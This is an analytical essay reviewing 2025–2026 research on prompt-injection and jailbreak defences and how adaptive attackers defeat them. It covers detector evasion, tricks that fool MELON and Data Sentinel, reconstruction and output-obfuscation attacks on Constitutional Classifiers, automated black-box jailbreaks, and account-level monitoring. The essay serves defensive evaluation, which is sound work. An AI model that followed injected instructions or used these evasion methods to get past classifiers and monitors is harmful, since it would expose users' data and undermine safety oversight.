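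Training on known attacks has a similar weakness. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train a model to resist a set of example attacks, in the hope that it will also resist attacks it has never seen. The attacker model often got past this training by imitating messages from the system. Nasr and colleagues point out that image recognition researchers had already found that training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures did not protect a classifier for long. Computing new attacks against the current model throughout training helped, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that training for agents is also brittle if the examples cover too few attack strategies.

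A detector is another neural network with blind spots of its own, so the attacker needs a text that fools two models at once. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, treated this as a single optimisation problem. They searched for a string of text that minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{attack} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{detect}.$$

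The first term is low when the agent is likely to use the tool the attacker wants. The second is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight.

One detector caught 61% of the original injections. After the search, it caught 1% of the new injections aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at another. A perplexity filter caught 65% of the gibberish strings produced by the ordinary GCG method, but only about 1% after Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that writes more readable strings.

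One study tested eight defences against prompt injection, including warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing and further training. Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half the cases. One of the two agents, built on Llama 3 8B, had followed only 9% of the original injections with no defence, so the optimised strings overcame the model's own resistance as well as the added defence. The result is weak evidence about commercial systems, because the models were small, there were only 100 test cases, and the attacker could see the parameters of both the agent and the detector.

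Nasr and colleagues reached similar results without access to the detectors' parameters, although their search received each detector's confidence score. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes. Making the detectors stricter would have been impractical because they already blocked too much legitimate material. An agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no defence, but 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI.

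The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel tests each document by telling a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document. If the model fails, the document has probably taken control of it. The attack avoided detection by redefining the user's task instead of overriding it. The user had asked whether a message was positive or negative, and the planted text presented this as a clue to whether the message was spam. The agent then gave the spam label, while the second model still repeated the secret word and so passed the test.

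The MELON defence runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise what the tools returned. An action that appears in both runs must have come from the planted text, because nothing else in the second run would prompt it. When the attacker did not know about MELON, its search still found injections that happened to work only in the first run, and it succeeded in 76% of cases. Nasr and colleagues then told the attacker how MELON worked, but not the exact wording of the second request. Knowing roughly what kind of request to expect was enough. The attacker soon wrote injections that told the agent not to carry out the attack when the task was a summary, which raised the success rate to 95%.

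### What the attacker gains from an answer

An attacker who can respond to failures gets more attempts and learns from each one. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tried to separate the effects of these two advantages. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one model tries to make another break a rule, for example by approving an unsuitable vendor or revealing a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered every earlier round, while the defender started each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

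In the first round, attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Claude and GPT-5.4, and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. After 15 rounds, their success rates were 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Jain and colleagues report a slightly different range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

Repetition without learning could explain the rise. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 14% of contests, which is close to the result for Gemini. To test this, Jain and colleagues compared two attackers on three scenarios, giving each 15 attempts per contest. The attacker with a record of its earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while the one without a record won none. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely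 to be chance, which suggests that repetition without learning helped very little in these scenarios.

The defender also benefits from memory. In another control, attackers won 57% of contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and 31% when it did. An attacker can often remove this advantage by opening a new session, and an email assistant that reads each message separately never has it.

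Jain and colleagues replayed attack sequences that had already worked against one of three models. The sequences succeeded 67% of the time against the same model and 12% of the time against a different one. This is another reason to distrust fixed lists of attacks, because an attack developed against one model is little guide to the weaknesses of another. Claude was much worse than Gemini at protecting a password but much better at recognising a forged instruction from a supposed authority. A list collected from either model would have made the other look safer than it was.

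They also found that an extra prompt can help. On six scenarios, they added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. The attacker could still adapt, but its success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In one forged-authority scenario, its wins fell from 13 in 45 contests to none, while in the password scenario they stayed at 18 in 45. These results cover only 15 rounds, and nobody has tried the added paragraph against a search with 800 queries.

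### From research prototypes to products

Companies can fairly object to applying these results to their products, most obviously because the attackers had a lot of help. A real product may block an account after a few suspicious attempts, and it doesn't show strangers its detector's confidence score.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They gave the attacker generous resources so that the results would reflect the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limits. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but they don't think a defence is comparable to encryption if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it within a day.

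This is a good way to define "robust", but a company deciding what to deploy also needs to know how much effort an attack takes. When the search succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 queries with no defence, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. Few products would stop a patient attacker from making 46 attempts across several accounts. An attacker using indirect injection can also buy the product and practise on their own mailbox, where no victim will report the attempts.

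*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker. The attacker did not know which defence it faced and saw only how often each injection succeeded. It had six rounds to improve, and a single injection had to work across several user requests. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, it raised the success rate from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, another detector, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate against PIGuard was only 4.6%.

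The objection about resources is therefore partly right. An attacker with few resources succeeds much less often than Nasr and colleagues' attackers did, although the models differ too much for a precise comparison. But the static result was misleading even for weaker attackers, because a defence that stopped every static attack failed against them more than a quarter of the time.

A second objection is that Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each defence by itself, whereas companies use several together. They say that their attacks also get past combinations of detectors. Their results for MetaSecAlign give a better idea of what combining does, because MetaSecAlign is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B and they also tested it behind each detector:

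| Added defence | Ordinary Llama: success rate | Median queries | MetaSecAlign: success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

The second layer of defence hardly changed how often the attacker eventually succeeded, but successful attacks took two to six times as many queries. The extra queries could matter a great deal if something else, such as account-level monitoring, limits the number of attempts, but they matter much less if the attacker can test attacks in private.

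The third objection is that most of the 12 defences were academic work. That is true, though Model Armor is a Google product, and the Protect AI and PromptGuard detectors also come from companies. None of the 12 had received nearly as much work as companies put into the classifiers they use for the most dangerous topics. A test of a research prototype also can't show how a leading developer's latest model will behave.

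Google DeepMind researchers have since tested such models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts, and together they had 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, every target failed at least sometimes:

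| Target | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | After 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gray Swan's tracker had reported that attackers compromised the same Argon model only 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The two figures are compatible because the swarm had about twenty times as many attempts and different goals. Kurakin and colleagues asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutoring session, because a model that treats an attacker's instructions as legitimate may still refuse to steal data on the grounds that theft is wrong. The test is a good measure of whether the model distinguishes legitimate instructions from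 an attacker's, but it probably overstates how often an attacker could get the model to do something plainly criminal.

The researchers had also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test that was closer to a real product, Gemini 3.6 Flash performed AgentDojo's tasks with all those defences switched on. The attacker, this time running on GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 of 80 cases within 25 queries. The researchers work for the company that makes Gemini, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

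They also report that human attackers may be succeeding less often. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for less than 1% of the attacks transferred from Gray Swan's contest. But those attacks were written for other targets, so the result counts as static in this comparison. It can't show how well the same contestants would do if they started again on the new models.

### Defences that have held so far

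Several defences published or retested in 2026 survived an attacker who adapted, mostly because they don't depend on a model recognising the attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defence setups against more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker was a language model that developed its strategies for extracting secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

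Code of this kind has an advantage over another language model because it can't be persuaded. The task also suited it, because the operator knew exactly which secrets to look for. A program can't so easily check whether the user would have wanted a payment. One attacker's 15,000 failures also don't prove that no successful attack exists. Microsoft's output filter in the EchoLeak case also checked for something specific, and it missed a link written in a different notation.

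Other defences limit what an agent may do after it has read untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any outside material, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They added that such systems suit fewer tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the 12 defences are therefore not a fair sample of those available in 2025.

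Ma and colleagues included four systems of this general type. Progent, which restricts the agent's tools according to the user's request, let through 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o mini and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. ROPE, which traces where each piece of information came from, resisted attacks about as well and reduced task completion by a similar amount. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. DRIFT, which uses a language model to judge part of the risk, let through a larger share of adaptive attacks than of fixed ones on every model, though the share stayed below 10%.

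These results are encouraging, but four of the researchers behind AutoDojo also developed ROPE. The tests also used the attacker with only six rounds, so the systems have passed an easier test than the one the 12 defences failed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a harder test should work. The attacker would know the policy and would also try to forge the labels that record where text came from, or talk the user into approving an action. The paper concluded in June 2026 that nobody yet knew whether these systems would withstand such an attacker.

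The evidence is weaker for defences that still depend on reading the text. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents. Its developers used their full knowledge of the filter to attack it, planting two passages on the document's own topic at opposite ends. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on another. This is a better test than reusing an old list of attacks, but they tried only one attack of their own design and did not let an attacker keep revising the text until something worked. The people who build a defence also may not be the best at imagining how it fails.

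*RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with a published reinforcement learning attack. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper left these runs out of its results rather than reporting a success rate of zero, because a failed search is no evidence of robustness. This was the right decision, since an attack that never starts learning hasn't tested the defence. Readers of any impressive result should therefore check whether the same attack worked on an undefended model.

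Testing habits have changed since 2025. *RAISED* and *MINE* both discuss attackers who know the defence, and *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a new attacker against each model it defends.

### Weak from the start, or weakened by age?

Nasr and colleagues' results mostly show that the defences were already weak when they were released, although the results are often taken to mean that defences wear out. The GCG method appeared in 2023, before RPO, and a version of it broke RPO 96% of the time. RPO therefore had this weakness from the start, but the original tests were not thorough enough to find it. The same is probably true of most of the 12 defences. An operator who lost confidence in one of them after seeing it fail had never had much protection from it against a determined attacker.

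Some defences weaken with age. Kurakin and colleagues measured this by keeping each target fixed and changing only the attacking model. Gemini 3.7 Flash withstood 150 tries in 79% of scenarios when the attacker ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in 31% when the attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 76% and 34%. Argon resisted the three Flash models in every scenario and another copy of Argon in 87%.

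Nearly all of the decline came with Argon, while moving from the first Flash attacker to the second and third changed little. A company that had retested its product with each new Flash model would have concluded that the defence remained effective. Argon was better at copying promising ideas from other agents. It was also better at making the attacker's action look necessary for the user's own task, the same principle that defeated Prompt Sandwiching.

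Attackers also accumulate knowledge. Kurakin and colleagues gave their agents a collection of strategies that had worked before. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with an empty collection that it couldn't add to, the target resisted 35% of scenarios. When the agents could add each new success and use it on later scenarios, the target resisted only 5%. Published jailbreaks and shared forum posts help human attackers in the same way, by letting them reuse with almost no effort an attack that took someone else a great deal of effort to develop.

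Finally, a defence can weaken because people start using the agent differently. Ma and colleagues grouped their tests by how much the user left the agent to find out. Attacks on an agent protected by the detector PIGuard succeeded 17% of the time when the request specified everything, such as a new address to put on an account, and 54% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list. An injection on a to-do list doesn't have to be phrased as an order, because the user has already asked the agent to carry out the entries. An operator who encourages customers to hand over their whole list therefore makes the detector much less useful, even without changing it.

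## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

AI companies have put far more work into a few classifiers for the most dangerous topics than anyone put into the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The best documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published two generations of the design since early 2025, along with the attacks that got through and how often each version refused ordinary requests.

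### Training from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question, rather than to stop every harmful answer. They argue that a person without expertise who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions. A single leaked answer would therefore help this person little, while a universal jailbreak would give them the equivalent of a model with no safeguards.

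Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. The rules in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. The developers then create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless text from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can write a new rule and generate examples for it without waiting to collect real attacks.

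The list of permitted topics was as important as the list of forbidden ones. Adding examples of harmless topics improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. Without these examples, a classifier is worse at telling school chemistry from weapons chemistry. Developers then have to make it more lenient to keep false alarms down, which lets more attacks through.

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers, both of them language models. One reads the user's input. The other reads the answer while the model is still writing it, and after each token estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. It stops the answer at the first token $t$ for which

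$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) > \theta,$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ is a threshold that the developers choose. A low threshold catches more attacks and interrupts more harmless answers. A long answer also gives the classifier hundreds of chances to make a mistake, since one high estimate is enough to stop it.

### A strict prototype and a usable version

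Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer qualified if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, and nine contained qualifying answers to more than six.

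Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by defeating the classifiers. Some participants reworded a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak was due to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

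Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, because a method that answered some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. He is right if one answer can do serious harm by itself. Sharma and colleagues were considering longer projects, which they illustrate with a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success at each step with full instructions and 50% with half the detail. Their best red-teamer, on a generous reading, got full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which gives an average chance of 77% per step. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, without the classifiers, and $0.77^{50}$, or about two in a million, with them. They acknowledge that the calculation exaggerates the protection, because a real person can ask again when a step fails.

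A bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. That made it commercially unusable, so the developers built a more lenient version, which covered only chemical weapons and protected a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, the model blocked 14% on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers.

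This was a static evaluation, since nobody revised the prompts after seeing what the classifiers blocked. But it was harder than most, because the developers had kept some kinds of jailbreak out of the training data and designed some of the prompts to get past classifiers.

In a separate comparison, the classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks far more than safety training, which had little effect. On a sample of prompts from the red-teaming programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on the ordinary model. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

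### The price of false alarms

The lenient version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Over 10 million harmless exchanges, that increase would mean 38,000 more refusals. The estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which the increase equals 19 refusals. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

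Real attacks are so rare that most flags will be mistakes. Suppose 100 people try to get help with a chemical weapon during those 10 million exchanges, and the classifiers catch 95 of them. Only about one flag in 400 is then a real attack. Now suppose the company lowers the threshold, which catches four of the remaining five but doubles the false alarms. For each additional attack it stops, it wrongly flags another 9,500 exchanges. Many people would accept that to keep nerve agent instructions from a would-be murderer, but hardly anyone would accept it to stop a routine phishing email. This helps explain why companies reserve their strictest filters for a few subjects.

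The refusals also fall mostly on particular users. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase in refusals. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A research chemist might switch to a competitor's model as a result. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the problem should shrink as models improve, but larger classifiers cost more to run.

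### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part. They spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The successful techniques included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing the name of a dangerous chemical with a harmless word, none of which was new in principle.

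The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have studied the attacks and retrained the classifiers. But a serious attacker could spend more than a week. Attackers had spent a similar number of hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the difference between none and one is too small to show which system was stronger.

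### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further red-teaming exposed weaknesses to two kinds of attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a *reconstruction attack*. The attacker scatters pieces of a request through a long, harmless text and has the model put them together, so the request never appears in one piece in the text the input classifier checks. The second is *output obfuscation*, in which the model disguises its answer. For example, a user might get the cooking assistant to call custard "yellow paint" and sponge "plaster". A classifier that checks only the answer could then mistake it for decorating advice.

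Disguises like these make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the hardest GPQA questions correctly, but only 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive faulty instructions. The gap between the two results worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

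Both weaknesses arose because the first generation of classifiers judged the input and the output separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation, so it can connect the yellow paint with the earlier agreement about custard. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, so they looked for a way to decide, with little compute, which conversations needed it.

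They settled on a *linear probe*. While a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it would otherwise discard. The probe turns them into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the activations at token $t$. Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

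Cunningham and colleagues made the probe much more accurate with two changes to its training. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one strange word would not stop an answer. They also gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, because a dangerous answer often begins harmlessly and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly treating the opening as safe.

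The finished system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks every exchange and refers suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to an exchange classifier. The final score for those is a weighted average:

$$z_{final} = 0.55\,z_{probe} + 0.45\,z_{classifier}.$$

An oversensitive probe is acceptable, because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check. The probe and the classifier also work better together than either does alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed.

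### How much the new design improved

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with paid red-teamers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals of live traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
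| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is beyond doubt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%, down from 23.7%.

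The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. The four designs also guarded different models, and the questions and prizes changed between tests. The three designs with an exchange classifier together had eight vulnerabilities in nearly a million attempts, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps.

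Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The older figure was the increase in refusals in a small sample with an early 2025 system. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison on live traffic, the new design cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%.

In January 2026, Anthropic said that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak for the finished system after about 1,700 hours of attempts. Participants in the bounty programme had also failed to find one for the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme is therefore a reasonable test of how a system withstands capable people with limited time, but a poor guide to what a specialist team could do.

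### An automated attack in February 2026

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at AISI, 2026) describes an automated attack that succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack had only black-box access, and its only feedback was whether the system had blocked each request. The resulting jailbreaks worked on biological misuse questions that the search had not used. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had beaten its classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no such attack that had beaten its input classifier without starting from a human-written attack.

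Davies and colleagues scored each answer by the share of expected technical details it contained. Before the attack, the average score was zero for both systems.

| System | Average score | Best of 50 tries | Cost of the search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | $330 | 660,000 |
| The same, with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | 80.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% | $210 | 800,000 |

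The scores measure how complete the answers were, not how often attacks succeeded. A score of 68% means that the average answer contained about two thirds of the expected details, and the averages leave out attempts that produced no answer. The two companies' scores aren't comparable because the questions differed.

Which version of the classifiers was attacked matters for judging Anthropic's newer design. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers that guarded Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, and identify them only by that date. Cunningham and colleagues began a trial of their finished system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic on 1 December. The attack was therefore probably on an earlier design, but neither paper confirms this, and a successful attack on one version doesn't prove that the next version would have failed to stop it. Davies and colleagues ran their GPT-5 tests on 6 and 7 November.

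The price of a few hundred dollars covers only the queries. The method took months to develop, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The team also needed a simple, human-found jailbreak to overcome the models' own refusals. Most of the work is research, though, so a second attacker would need to do much less if the first one shared the method, and AISI therefore withheld important details and the attack texts.

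AISI told both companies at least six weeks before publication, and both have developed countermeasures. Davies and colleagues doubt that a better classifier alone would solve the problem, because their method searches for whatever weakness a classifier has instead of relying on a particular one.

### Giving attackers less to learn from

Developers can slow such searches by limiting what each refusal reveals. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), a FAR.AI and AISI study of layered safeguards, recommends making refusals look the same whether they come from a classifier or from the model. It also recommends running each request through every layer, even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't show which layer that was. Finally, it advises companies to keep their classifiers and any closely related models private, and to train the classifiers on data or base models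 that outsiders don't have, since an attacker could otherwise practise on a similar system.

These measures keep legitimate users from learning why the system refused them, which makes it harder to rephrase a question or complain. The company also pays for checks whose outcome it already knows. The measures would do little against AISI's attack, which depended only on whether the system had blocked a request, something a company can hardly hide from its users.

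### Account-level monitoring

Like other automated searches, AISI's attack set off a great many flags before it succeeded. Davies and colleagues ran it on accounts exempt from bans, and they note that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. Anthropic had suggested in 2025 that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers.

Several flags on one account can be much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. At the newer system's refusal rate of 0.05%, a harmless user with 1,000 exchanges would get half a flag on average. If false alarms were independent, only about one such user in 6,000 would get five or more. An attacker would reach five flags after about 500 queries if 1% were flagged, and the share in a real search is surely far higher. AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers needed 660,000 queries. A company could therefore investigate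 every account with five flags and catch the attacker early, while bothering very few other people.

False alarms cluster among certain users, however, because the same people keep asking about the same subjects. The first-generation classifiers raised the refusal rate on chemistry conversations by about nine times the average increase. If the newer system is equally uneven, a chemist with 1,000 exchanges would get four or five flags on average, and nearly half of all such chemists would come under investigation. A company would have to compare users with others in the same field, or have someone read the conversations before closing an account.

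An attacker can also spread the search over many accounts. If each account lasts 500 queries, 660,000 queries require 1,320 accounts. Getting that many is a nuisance for an amateur, but not for a criminal group that buys accounts in bulk or steals API keys, as some of the groups Anthropic has caught did. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all traffic, such as hundreds of new accounts sending variations of the same text. This is harder with business customers, because flags triggered by thousands of people may be mixed together under a single key.

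Monitoring is also much better at catching people who are searching for a jailbreak than people who already have one. Someone who has built or bought a universal jailbreak can open a new account and ask a few questions. If the classifier misses them, there may be no flags to count. A company that caught the search could retrain its classifier on the recorded attempts before the attacker finished, but only if someone reviewed them quickly enough.

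The most effective forms of monitoring are also the most intrusive. To link accounts by what they send, a company has to keep conversations and compare them across customers, including lawyers and doctors with a duty of confidentiality. Storing only the number and time of each user's flags would expose much less, but would not show that two accounts were being used for the same attack. Identity checks would make new accounts more expensive for attackers, but would exclude people with good reasons to remain anonymous. Davies and colleagues write only that such systems "may be able to detect" an attack like theirs.

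## Retraining, patching and limits on what an agent may do

When monitoring catches an attack, the developer can use the record of it to repair the defence. This makes the defence harder to break until someone finds a new attack, so the developer has to keep repairing it for as long as the product exists. Developers can also limit what a successful attack can do, so that safety depends less on recognising the attack. Against jailbreaks, they rely mostly on repairs, because the harm usually comes from the answer itself. Against prompt injection, they can use both approaches, because the attacker usually gains little until the agent acts.

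### The repair cycle

A repair begins when someone finds an attack that works, through red-teaming, an outside report or the developer's own logs. The developer generates variants of the attack so that the repair covers the idea and not just one wording. It then retrains the model on those variants or adds a filter. Testers then either replay the old attacks or let an attacker search for new ones that get past the repair.

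Suppose a user gets a trifle recipe from the cooking assistant by asking for a story about a pastry chef. The developer has a language model write a thousand similar stories about other cooks and desserts, and trains the filter to block them while allowing ordinary stories. Replaying the original request would show only that the filter now blocks it. A tester free to try something else might find that asking for a radio play still works.

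How quickly developers notice and repair jailbreaks also matters. If a new working jailbreak appears every 30 days and the developer takes ten days to notice and repair it, the assistant is vulnerable a third of the time. Noticing and repairing it in five days would halve that, even if new jailbreaks were just as easy to find.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose in *Rapid Response* to adapt defences quickly once a new attack appears, because attackers had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release. They tested this on three models with an input classifier, using six known jailbreak strategies, including Crescendo, many-shot prompts and ciphers. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy, and a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each example. The best of five methods retrained the classifier on these imitations. It cut the attack success rate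 more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for unseen variants, such as Morse code instead of a simpler cipher.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. After retraining on the original examples alone, attacks across both groups still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when all the imitations were included. Another method used a language model to write text patterns for a filter to match. It worked well on attacks of the same kind but much less well on unseen variants, so new wording would probably defeat it sooner than the retrained classifier.

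Peng and colleagues prepared all the test attacks in advance, so no attacker searched for weaknesses in the retrained classifier. They leave the study of attackers who know about the method to future research. They also note that rapid repair suits misuse that takes many exchanges with the model, because the developer has time to respond. It is a poor safeguard if a single answer can cause serious harm.

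### Retraining Gemini

Google DeepMind reran its attacks after retraining Gemini. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if Gemini uses a tool to send the attacker private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know this information and needs one text that works on many users. Against Gemini 2.0 without added defences, finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

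To retrain the model, the team created conversations involving many different tools and used automated attacks to generate thousands of successful injections. For each one, they produced a response that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. They then ran three attack methods again to search for injections that worked against Gemini 2.5.

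The table gives the share of test cases in which each method's best text obtained the passport number:

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

After retraining, attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average. Beam Search, which adds random-looking strings, almost stopped working, while TAP and Actor Critic, which write ordinary language, remained much more successful. The retraining examples had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and TAP's success rate in the calendar test hardly changed. An agent may therefore be less resistant to injection when its developer adds a new tool, although some of the protection carried over against the other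 two methods.

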